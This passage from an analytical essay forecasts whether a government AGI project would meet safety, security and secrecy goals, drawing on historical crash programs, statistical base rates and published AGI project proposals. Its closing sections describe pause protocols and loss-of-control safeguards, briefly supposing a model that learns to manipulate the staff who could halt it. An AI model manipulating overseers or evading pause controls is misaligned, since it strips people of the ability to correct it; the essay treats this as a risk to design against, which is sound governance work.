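Grimes used the lowest value, to be generous to the conspirators. On that value, a group that wants at most a 5 percent chance of exposure over five years can have about 2,500 members. For ten years the limit is about 1,250. His formula gives these chances of exposure for a small program, for a group the size of the wartime staff at Los Alamos and for the whole Manhattan Project:

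| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest *p* | Chance of exposure, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2% | 69% |
| 125,000 | 3 | 70% | 95% |

If all 125,000 workers had understood the Manhattan Project's purpose, the secret would probably have leaked even at the lowest leak rate. If only 2,000 understood it, the risk at that rate falls to 2 percent. This is the best argument for compartmentalization, but the last column shows that compartmentalization helps much less if people are worse at keeping secrets.

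Grimes's original paper contained a mathematical error. When the number of people who know a secret changes over time, the model has to add up the risk year by year, but Grimes multiplied the current year's risk by the total time. His graphs therefore showed that the chance a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, describes finding the mistake with a simple computer simulation.

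Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced *φt* with the integral of *φ* over time. Results for a constant number of people, including those above, did not change. For a one-time event whose participants gradually die, the number of people at which the risk passes 5 percent rose from about 650 to 1,328, and the new figure covers ten years. The model still never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, even if millions of people know, because *φ* can never exceed 1.

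The data are a bigger problem than the algebra. There are only three cases, and the highest estimate of *p* is 60 times the lowest. All three secrets came out, so the sample excludes secrets that people are still keeping, which biases the estimate of *p* upward. But Grimes counted whole institutions as in on the secret, which biases it downward. If 300 NSA employees knew about PRISM instead of 30,000, the estimate for that case would be 100 times higher. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

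In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret program. A telephone company technician and two NSA employees had raised the alarm about the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, with little effect. Snowden succeeded because he had documents to prove his claims.

The Manhattan Project supports Hagen. If its 1,500 known leaks came from about 100,000 workers over two years, the yearly rate was 7.5 leaks per 1,000 workers, or roughly 1,800 times Grimes's lowest value of *p*. None of those leaks exposed the project. Even a leak from one of the seven briefed members of Congress did no damage. Statecraft retells House Speaker Sam Rayburn's account of catching the man talking to a reporter and persuading the reporter not to write about it.

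The assumption that people act independently is as doubtful for leaks as it was for spies. According to the District History, workers kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front, motives that most of them shared. Grimes's percentages are therefore too uncertain to use as forecasts.

### Traces that outsiders could see

Grimes's model covers only exposure by insiders. The Soviet bomb program had no known traitors, but debris from its first test crossed the Soviet border. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive particles that drift for thousands of miles. Aircraft can collect them on filter paper, and the proportions of different isotopes, which decay at different known rates, show roughly when the explosion took place.

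The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity. On 9 September, the head of the CIA reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific to Truman, according to Foreign Policy. Laboratories then dated the explosion to between 26 and 29 August, according to an official history released through the National Security Archive. Truman announced the test on 23 September without explaining how the United States knew about it (Burr, 2009).

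According to History News Network, the announcement evidently shocked Soviet leaders, who did not know that the United States could detect a test. The Soviet news agency replied vaguely that large construction projects required a lot of blasting, and added that the Soviet Union had known the secret of the bomb since 1947.

The Soviet atomic program hid its progress well enough to surprise the CIA, but the United States still detected its test. This was partly luck, because the American monitoring system was already working about two years before anyone expected there to be a test.

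The Soviet public had never heard of the N1 Moon rocket program, but American intelligence knew a good deal about it because a Moon rocket is hard to hide. American satellites photographed the enormous launch pads during construction in the mid-1960s and later photographed the rocket itself. A satellite photograph taken a month after the N1 explosion of July 1969 showed the ruined pad.

After Apollo 11 landed, Soviet officials claimed that their country had not been racing to put people on the Moon, and many people in the West believed them. The Soviet press admitted in 1989 that there had been a race, and that year visiting American engineers saw an unused lunar lander in Moscow. The denial lasted two decades partly because the United States kept its evidence secret. NASA's head, James Webb, had warned about a giant Soviet rocket in the 1960s, but he could not publish the photographs without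 revealing what American satellites could see.

### Corona's cover story

The Corona program photographed Soviet territory from satellites. Its managers could not hide rocket launches on the California coast, so they hid the purpose of the launches. The Air Force called the program Discoverer and said it would test satellites, carry out biological experiments and practice recovering capsules from orbit. One early flight carried four mice. In August 1960 officials displayed the first capsule ever recovered from orbit, which held an American flag. The next capsule, recovered a week later, held film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 spy plane flights combined. The public was told only that the Air Force had recovered another capsule.

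The Discoverer cover story became less convincing over time. American journalists guessed that the satellites carried cameras, and in 1962 the Air Force stopped using the Discoverer name and classified its satellite launches. In 1964 a capsule came down in Venezuela, where farmers found it and people took pieces as souvenirs. The program then replaced the "secret" markings on its capsules with a reward offer in several languages.

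By 1964 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was joking to an American visitor about exchanging satellite photographs. The Soviets knew they were being watched from space, but there is no sign that they knew exactly how good the cameras were or which places they had photographed. Those details stayed secret until the 1995 declassification.

There is also no known theft of Corona's technology. The photographic satellite that the Soviet Union flew in 1962 had a different design, based on the capsule that had carried the first cosmonauts. Corona's safety record looks clean too. Its many early failures destroyed rockets and satellites but caused no known deaths, and launch crews timed flights to avoid the trains that crossed the base. Corona's files have been open for 30 years, so a concealed accident would probably have come to light.

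### How well governments detect hidden weapons programs

The experience of outsiders who tried to detect later secret nuclear and biological weapons programs provides another check on how well programs stayed hidden. The dates below are approximate because outsiders usually suspected a program before they had strong evidence of it.

| Program | Began | Strong evidence abroad | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
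| Israeli reactor at Dimona | 1958 | 1960 | Aerial photographs and reports from people in the country |
| Soviet biological weapons, after the treaty banning them | 1973 | 1989 | A senior scientist who defected |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1974 | 1977 | Soviet satellite photographs of a test site |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | Inspections and a defector after the Gulf War |
| Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |

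The gap ranges from two to 16 years, with a median of six. For comparison, the Manhattan Project needed about three years to build a bomb. The true median is probably longer because the table, like Grimes's data, leaves out any program that nobody has found. Outsiders who knew that a program existed also did not always know how far it had got. They learned that South Africa had built six bombs only when its president announced it in 1993, after the country had dismantled them.

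The Soviet biological program was the hardest to detect because it worked in laboratories that looked civilian. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret known to its 30,000 or more employees would have an 84 percent chance of coming out within 16 years, so either the program was lucky or, more likely, most of its staff knew very little. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for more than a decade.

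Intelligence agencies may miss a hidden program for years, but they can also wrongly conclude that one exists, so a government can provoke a rival even without a program. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, but inspectors found neither after the 2003 invasion. The agencies had missed much of Iraq's weapons work before 1991 and had reason to fear missing it again.

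### Secrecy scores and the remaining verdicts

All five programs below score "partly met" on secrecy, although they failed in different ways. The Manhattan Project, the British bomb and the Soviet lunar program would drop to "not met" if only secrecy from the main rival counted. The Soviet bomb would rise to "met" if secrecy were judged only up to the day of the test. Apollo and the two vaccine programs publicly announced their aims and progress, so their secrecy score is "not set".

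The Soviet lunar program should also get a security score. No spy is known to have stolen its designs, though they were worth stealing. In the 1990s an American company bought dozens of engines built for an improved version of the program's N1 rocket because they were more efficient than comparable American engines.

| Program | Goal | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Secrecy | Partly met | It hid from its enemies, most of Congress and the public, but not from the Soviet Union. |
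| Soviet atomic bomb | Secrecy | Partly met | It hid its progress from American analysts, but the United States detected its first test within days. |
| British atomic bomb | Secrecy | Partly met | Parliament and the public learned few details before the test, but Fuchs was informing Moscow. |
| Soviet crewed lunar program | Secrecy | Partly met | The Soviet public did not learn the truth until 1989, but American satellites had watched the launch site from the mid-1960s. |
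| Soviet crewed lunar program | Security | Met | There is no known theft of its rocket or engine designs. |
| Corona | Safety | Met | It caused no known deaths in 145 missions, despite many failed launches. |
| Corona | Security | Met | There is no known theft of its cameras or satellite designs. |
| Corona | Secrecy | Partly met | Moscow knew that American satellites were photographing it, but the program's details stayed secret until 1995. |

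## From ten programs to a probability

The ten programs have 30 scores in total, and 20 of those count towards a success rate. The other ten are "never tested" or "not set", which the scoring rule leaves out.

| Program | Safety | Security | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Not met | Met | Partly met |
| British atomic bomb | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
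| Corona | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Apollo | Partly met | Not set | Not set |
| Soviet crewed lunar program | Never tested | Met | Partly met |
| Swine flu vaccination | Not met | Not set | Not set |
| Synthetic fuels | Never tested | Not set | Not set |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Never tested | Met | Partly met |
| Operation Warp Speed | Partly met | Partly met | Not set |

The strict rate counts only "met" as success, and the lenient rate also counts "partly met".

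| Goal | Met | Partly met | Not met | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Security | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Secrecy | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

Corona is the only program that fully met its safety goal. On the strict reading, programs protected their technology much better than they protected people, but on the lenient reading they did equally well at both.

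### From a count to an estimate

These raw shares are poor forecasts because there are so few cases. No program fully met its secrecy goal, but it would be foolish to conclude that a future program has no chance of doing so. The beta-binomial method avoids such extremes by combining the count with a mild starting assumption. It has four steps:

1. Choose a prior, which is a distribution showing how plausible each value of the underlying success rate *p* is before looking at the cases. A beta distribution is convenient here. Its height at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), where *a* and *b* set its shape.
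2. Count *k* successes in *n* programs. If each program succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of that record is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*).
3. Multiply the two expressions. The product is another beta distribution, called the posterior, with *k* + *a* in place of *a* and *n* − *k* + *b* in place of *b*.
4. Take the posterior's average, (*k* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). This is also the probability that the next program of the same kind will succeed.

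The prior acts like *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures added to the real ones. Laplace's rule of succession sets both to 1, which makes every value of *p* equally plausible at the start and gives (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Jeffreys' prior sets both to one half and gives (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), so the data count for slightly more. For safety on the strict reading, Jeffreys' prior gives 1.5/8, or 19 percent, and Laplace's rule gives 2/9, or 22 percent.

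Laplace used his rule to estimate the chance that the Sun would rise tomorrow, and warned that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. The formula suits a forecaster who knows only the count, so someone who knows more about a particular program should treat the result as a starting point.

The posterior also gives an interval. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) compares the usual ways of calculating one. The standard textbook interval performs badly in small samples. If the true rate is one half and there are 12 cases, a 95 percent interval contains the true rate only 85 percent of the time. With no successes, it shrinks to a single point at zero, which implies certainty even when there are only six programs. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the interval from Jeffreys' prior, which cuts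 off 2.5 percent of the posterior at each end, or an older one by Edwin Wilson, which needs only a short formula.

| Goal | Reading | Jeffreys' estimate | 95% interval (Jeffreys) | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Strict | 19% | 2% to 50% | 22% |
| Safety | Lenient | 69% | 35% to 94% | 67% |
| Security | Strict | 56% | 23% to 86% | 56% |
| Security | Lenient | 69% | 35% to 94% | 67% |
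| Secrecy | Strict | 7% | 0% to 33% | 13% |
| Secrecy | Lenient | 93% | 67% to 100% | 88% |

The intervals are between 33 and 63 percentage points wide. For security on the strict reading, we can't tell from the record whether programs usually succeed or usually fail. The safety result is more informative, since it leaves only about a 1 in 40 chance that the underlying rate of full success is above one half. Adding more cases would narrow the intervals slowly. With 30 programs, half of them successful, the interval would still run from 33 to 67 percent.

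The intervals for secrecy are the narrowest, but they depend most on the method. When a count is zero, the upper limit is 33 percent with the ordinary Jeffreys interval and 39 percent with Wilson's formula. It is 46 percent with the modified Jeffreys interval, which Brown and colleagues offer because the ordinary one too often misses the true rate when that rate is very near 0 or 1. All three limits are below 50 percent, so complete secrecy was probably the exception.

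### Meeting all three goals at once

Only the three bomb programs and Corona have a countable score on all three goals. None of the four fully met all three, and only Corona met all three at least partly. With Jeffreys' prior, the estimated probability that a program meets all three goals is 10 percent if only full successes count and 30 percent if partial ones count too. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on four cases, and the Wilson interval for the 30 percent figure runs from 5 to 70 percent.

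Multiplying the three separate lenient estimates would give a higher figure, 44 percent, but the goals may not be independent, and meeting one could even make another harder to meet. The police state that kept foreign agents out of the Soviet bomb program also silenced anyone who might have objected to dumping waste in the Techa River. The American and British programs were less dangerous to their workers and neighbors, but Fuchs, a Soviet spy, worked in both. With so few programs, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

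### Which choices move the rates

The estimates depend on choices that another author might have made differently. The table below shows the estimates recalculated with Jeffreys' prior under three changes. Each cell gives the strict estimate, then the lenient one.

| Programs counted | Safety | Security | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 19% / 69% | 56% / 69% | 7% / 93% |
| All except the Manhattan Project and Apollo | 25% / 58% | 64% / 79% | 8% / 92% |
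| The three atomic programs as one case | 25% / 69% | 64% / 81% | 10% / 90% |
| All, weighted by similarity to an AGI project | 19% / 70% | 55% / 65% | 7% / 93% |

For each goal, the estimate changes most when "partly met" counts as a success instead of a failure. This adds 50 percentage points to the estimate for safety, 86 for secrecy and 12.5 for security. The increase for secrecy is so large because all six programs rated on it partly met the goal. Any single figure for safety or secrecy therefore mostly reflects how its author treats partial success. The strict rate, which counts partial success as failure, suits a forecaster who wants the chance of avoiding serious harm altogether, because the lenient rate counts Apollo as a success even though three astronauts died on the ground.

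The two famous programs, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, both score "partly met" on safety, so removing them raises the strict estimate and lowers the lenient one. It also raises the estimate for security, because the Manhattan Project was one of only two programs that failed on security. Removing Apollo doesn't affect the security or secrecy estimates, since it set neither goal.

The three atomic bomb programs are linked, so the table counts each as a third of a case. Together they add a third of a success on security, which raises the strict security estimate to 64 percent. If the group instead counted as one case with the majority verdict of "not met", the estimate would be 58 percent. The secrecy estimate changes only because the prior has more influence when there are fewer cases.

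None of these changes to the list of programs moves an estimate outside the original 95 percent interval for the same reading. The uncertainty from having so few cases is larger than the effect of any of these changes. Treating partial success differently does move the safety and secrecy estimates outside their intervals, because it changes what they measure.

### Weighting programs by similarity

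A forecaster may think a bomb program is a better guide to an AGI project than a flu vaccine program. The forecaster can then give the better guides more weight without discarding the others. These weights depend on judgement, so the rule for setting them should be simple enough for a reader to change.

The weights in the table give each program one point for each of these features, which an AGI project would probably share:

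- A rival state wanted the same technology.
- The government kept much of the work secret.
- An accident with the finished product could harm many people outside the program.

The three bomb programs and SDI each get three points. Corona, the Soviet lunar program and Warp Speed each get two, and Apollo and the swine flu program each get one. The synthetic fuels program gets none, but this doesn't affect the results because it has no countable score on any goal.

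The weighted success rate is the total weight of the successful programs divided by the total weight of all programs. For safety, the weights add up to 15 and Corona contributes 2, so the strict rate is 13 percent before adding the prior.

Unequal weights make a sample behave as if it were smaller. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, for which *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) gives the formula:

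*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here *w* is the weight of each case. If all the weights are equal, the formula returns the actual number of cases. Cases with weights close to zero add almost nothing. *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, describes the result as approximately the number of independent, equally weighted observations that would give the same precision.

For safety, the squared weights add up to 37, so the effective sample size is 15²/37, or 6.1 instead of 7. It is 6.8 for security and 5.8 for secrecy. The beta-binomial method then uses the effective sample size as *n*, and *n* times the weighted rate as *k*. For safety on the strict reading, this gives (0.81 + 0.5)/(6.1 + 1), or 19 percent, the same as without weights.

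Mild weights change little here because the programs most like an AGI project include both good and bad results. Extreme weights can change the estimate a lot. If a forecaster treats the Manhattan Project as ten times as relevant as any other program, the strict security estimate falls from 56 to 32 percent, because the Manhattan Project counts as a failure. But weighting this heavily for relevance discards most of the evidence, leaving an effective sample size of only 16²/106, or 2.4, and a Wilson interval of 3 to 78 percent.

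The effective sample size assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* notes. That assumption is doubtful for security, where both failures have the highest possible weight. The measure also ignores links between cases, so three bomb programs with equal weights count as three full cases even though they shared a spy.

If the bomb programs are counted as a single case because they share a history, and that case is given a weight of three because they resemble an AGI project, the strict security estimate is 64 percent. At least with these weights, their shared history therefore affects the estimate more than their similarity to an AGI project does.

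### How much one verdict matters

With seven cases, changing one verdict from failure to success moves Jeffreys' estimate by one eighth, or 12.5 points. With six cases it moves the estimate by 14 points. A dispute over a single program can therefore matter as much as any of the choices about which programs to count. These are the disputes with the largest effects:

| If a reader decides that | Estimate affected | From | To |
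|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals did steal SDI's important secrets | Security, strict | 56% | 44% |
| The Los Alamos deaths and the Windscale fire make the American and British bomb programs safety failures | Safety, lenient | 69% | 44% |
| Only secrecy from the main rival matters | Secrecy, lenient | 93% | 50% |
| The Soviet bomb program only needed to stay hidden until its first test | Secrecy, strict | 7% | 21% |

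Defining secrecy as secrecy from the main rival changes the estimate more than dropping or reweighting programs does, because it turns three partial successes into failures. A forecast about secrecy is of little use unless the forecaster specifies whom the secret is meant to be kept from.

The Soviet lunar program, synthetic fuels and SDI ended too early for a safety verdict, which adds more uncertainty. Counting all three as safety failures would make the strict estimate 14 percent, while counting them as successes would make it 41 percent. The same assumptions put the lenient estimate between 50 and 77 percent.

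Leaving out SDI and synthetic fuels, the two borderline crash programs, lowers the security estimates to 50 percent on the strict reading and 64 percent on the lenient one. The safety estimates don't change, because neither program has a countable safety score.

### The nearest published base rate

The closest published work examines how often the US government controlled important innovations, rather than how often programs met their goals. A 2024 study did this to provide a starting point for forecasting whether the government would control the first AGI. It used cases from 1886 to 2023 that the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled. They covered technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious scientific projects that succeeded, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

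The study defined control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology. Some innovations had several developers, so the study allowed fractional counts. It counted the digital computer, for example, as one third under government control. In total, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28 percent.

| Innovations | Government-controlled | Total | Rate |
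|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
| Costing the equivalent of over $1 billion | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Costing less | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

The study counted an innovation as expensive if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would come to more than a billion dollars in today's economy. Because AGI will probably be expensive to develop, the study gave each expensive innovation three times the weight of a cheaper one. This raised the overall rate to 13.7/43.5, or 31 percent, and reduced the effective sample size, by the formula above, from 27.5 to about 21.

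The study's author presented these figures as exploratory, and the intervals support that caution. With counts rounded to whole cases, the table in Brown and colleagues gives intervals of 15 to 47 percent for the overall rate (8 of 28), 13 to 56 percent for wartime (5 of 16) and 4 to 44 percent for peacetime (2 of 12). The wartime and peacetime intervals overlap so much that the apparent effect of war could be due to chance. The author also acknowledged that the comparison is in effect between the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War and all other years, so something else about the period might explain the difference.

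A reader of the study objected that it had misapplied the idea of control. The study scored the airplane as zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government during the Second World War. It also gave zero to decoding the human genome, a project that the government had started, largely funded and directed. The reader also found the list arbitrary. It included both "nanotechnology", a whole field, and one narrow technique in protein design. It also included the standard model of particle physics but left out relativity, quantum mechanics and neural networks.

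The author replied that most of the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who had given reasons for them, and that the labels were reasonable on average. The airplane scored zero because its inventors, the Wright brothers, did not work for the government. Many innovations were missing because time was short.

The reader replied that, by this logic, the government could never control AI, because the inventors of neural networks had worked with little government involvement. The author responded that nobody knows which step towards AGI will be decisive, so it made sense to use innovations that the study had judged at different stages. The author agreed that a better method would score control at each stage and weight the stages by their importance for AGI.

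The reader had the stronger case. Government control often changes as a technology develops, so labeling a technology "government-controlled" means little unless the label specifies the stage. Reclassifying just the airplane and the genome as government-controlled would raise the overall rate from 28 to 35 percent, as high as the study's wartime rate.

In a later, more detailed version, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to estimate the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming an American developer built it by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished system.

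The participants saw data on 35 past American innovations in five reference classes. The share that were government-led varied widely:

| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |

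The choice of class could therefore more than triple the base rate. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* combines the five classes in a simple statistical model, which gives 59 percent when they are weighted equally (90 percent interval: 21 to 88 percent). That estimate is about twice the 2024 study's rate, but the two are hard to compare because the later data leave out innovations developed elsewhere and use a different definition.

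The participants' average forecast was 34 percent, far below the model's figure. Eight of the eleven said the historical data had led them to raise their forecasts, but their final answers stayed close to their initial ones. Their average 90 percent interval, 11 to 61 percent, was nearly as wide as most of the intervals for the ten crash programs.

These studies estimate who will control a technology, but they don't estimate whether the project will be safe. The Manhattan Project, for example, was government-led but failed on security. A forecaster could take the chance that a government leads an AGI project from the control studies, and the chance that such a project then meets its goals from the crash programs. The 28 percent is the share of innovations that the US government controlled, not the share of government projects that succeeded.

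## What AGI project proposals promise

The success rates of the ten crash programs can inform a forecast only for goals that an AGI project sets. Some AGI project proposals set conditions that an outsider could later check, while others offer general assurances or omit a goal.

### Calls for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government AGI project to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that some form of the project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers moving to a secure site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recounts his argument that alarming demonstrations or accidents would get the attention of the national security agencies, and that officials would then consider steps as drastic as nationalizing the research. Aschenbrenner cared most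 about theft, and had criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking. He also hoped the project would be far enough ahead of China to slow down when safety required it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). The Commission wanted long-term contracts for AI companies and top priority for their supplies. Its recommendation sets no safety, security or secrecy goal, so a project that followed it exactly would score "not set" on all three.

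Other proposals call for a looser partnership with companies. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), an opinion piece by the economist Sebastien Laye, proposes that the government define and test an AI system able to do ten years of AI research in one year. The government would also coordinate computing power and protect companies from hostile foreign entities. Laye is certain that this would succeed within a year. He hardly mentions safety, although the original Warp Speed kept large trials and a regulator that could reject a vaccine. He also writes that Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasting exercise confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible. This overstates the result, because participants gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance on average.

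*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) opposes a national AGI project, which it rates as having a high risk of losing control of AI.

### Size and secrecy

An AGI project would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project because of its size. Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much computing the United States could assemble if it spent 0.8 percent of GDP a year, or about $244 billion. That was NASA's whole share at the peak of Apollo, about twice what Apollo itself took. Three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day training run of this many arithmetic operations:

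0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chip performance per dollar improving 30 percent each year. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. Chips run at about 40 percent of their top speed, and using less precise arithmetic doubles the total.

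Berg and Ho also made an estimate from projected sales by the chipmaker Nvidia, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a leading AI chip of 2023) and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model in mid-2025. They put this about two years ahead of the existing trend.

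The estimate leaves out several obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and such a large jump would need time for trial runs. Berg and Ho also assumed that spending would rise from 2025, but no such project has begun, so a new one would almost certainly miss the 2027 date.

Money alone would not give a national project an advantage over companies. Harris and Harris cite forecasts that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, already more than the Apollo-sized budget. A government could gain an advantage by pooling companies' computing resources, which Berg and Ho estimate would give the largest project four to five times as much computing.

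The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Harris and Harris, of Gladstone AI, interviewed over 100 specialists and found universal agreement that the United States could not hide such a site from its rivals. Intelligence specialists also advised against splitting it across several states, because spies could attack the links between the sites.

Harris and Harris would therefore keep the research secret but not the project's existence, much as Corona's managers did in its later years. Even this would be difficult. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain that idea to another in ten minutes.

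Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose much stricter secrecy. MAGIC would be an international facility, the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for revealing classified information. As evidence that this can work, Hausenloy and colleagues say the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946. But the government announced the project in August 1945, and Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years.

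The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends the opposite. In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario for its preferred policy, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Each side accepts that the other could destroy its computing hardware.

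Openness of this kind replaces the problem of leaks with the problem of hidden projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. If there were 27 million H100-equivalents, the 1.5 percent not found would be about 400,000. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, those chips could train a model using about ten times as much computing as the largest model in mid-2025 used. Whether finding 98.5 percent is enough therefore depends on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model.

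### Keeping models from rivals

Harris and Harris set the most demanding security goal. They want a national project to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level of a widely used scale, at which it could withstand priority operations by the most capable states. SL5 requires completely isolated networks, routine inspection of devices and formal verification of key hardware. One expert told them that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years to reach, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centers.

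Harris and Harris worry about sabotage as well as theft. A former special forces operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data center for more than six months. Sabotage could also make theft easier, because a project that lost its secure site might have to move its models to a less secure one. Harris and Harris also want intensive vetting and continuous monitoring of staff, as well as offensive operations against rival projects. Many of their claims rest on anonymous interviews, and they blacked out the most sensitive passages, so outsiders can't check those claims.

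*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organization Forethought, includes a draft treaty whose goal is that nobody can steal the models, "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks". The plan is based on Intelsat, the international satellite body founded in 1964. The project's nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted model weights.

One way to divide the weights is Shamir's secret sharing. The project would treat the secret as a number, *s*, and choose a random curve that starts from it:

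*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Each country gets one point on the curve. Any *k* points are enough to reconstruct the curve and recover *s*, but fewer than *k* reveal nothing about *s*. If *k* were five, a thief would have to steal points from five of the nine countries. This protects the weights in storage, but the project must reassemble them to run the model, and a thief could steal them then.

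It can be hard to tell whether a project has met even a precise security goal, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Officials running an AGI project could believe for years that nothing had been stolen, as the Manhattan Project's officials did.

### Conditions for stopping

The international proposals aim for safety partly by banning dangerous work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest prohibiting any outside training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher. MAGIC's researchers would stop building if they could not prove their models safe, but the proposal gives no standard of proof.

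Forethought asks for extensive testing to "minimise the risk of loss of control". A later vote would set the rules for scaling up, and the United States would hold 52 percent of that vote. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the vote. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, so all nine founders together would only just reach that threshold. Each founder would have access to a kill switch for the data centers. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress, and its author has since become more hesitant about it.

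Harris and Harris would halt development if there were a serious security breach, if evidence showed that the AI would be too difficult to control, or if oversight were likely to fail. Separate leaders for strategy, security and control would have to approve major decisions. The AI researchers they asked typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 percent, but Harris and Harris don't say what chance would be low enough to proceed. They also want the project to move fast, which would put pressure on anyone considering a halt.

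### Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a US government AGI project could stop itself. It takes no position on whether the government should start one.

Her first feature is a system for passing warnings up to the project's leaders. Technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was to test after every doubling of effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, while Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase. A 500-fold increase would trigger eight reports under the first rule and four under the second.

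Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modeled on CRITIC, a US intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for urgent messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a panel, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants whistleblower protection for anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing whistleblower law for contractors requires a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove for AI.

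The second feature, a set of pause protocols, would let even junior technical staff halt a training run. They would contact a designated senior colleague, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Giving so many people this power makes sabotage easier, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval after an hour would limit the damage.

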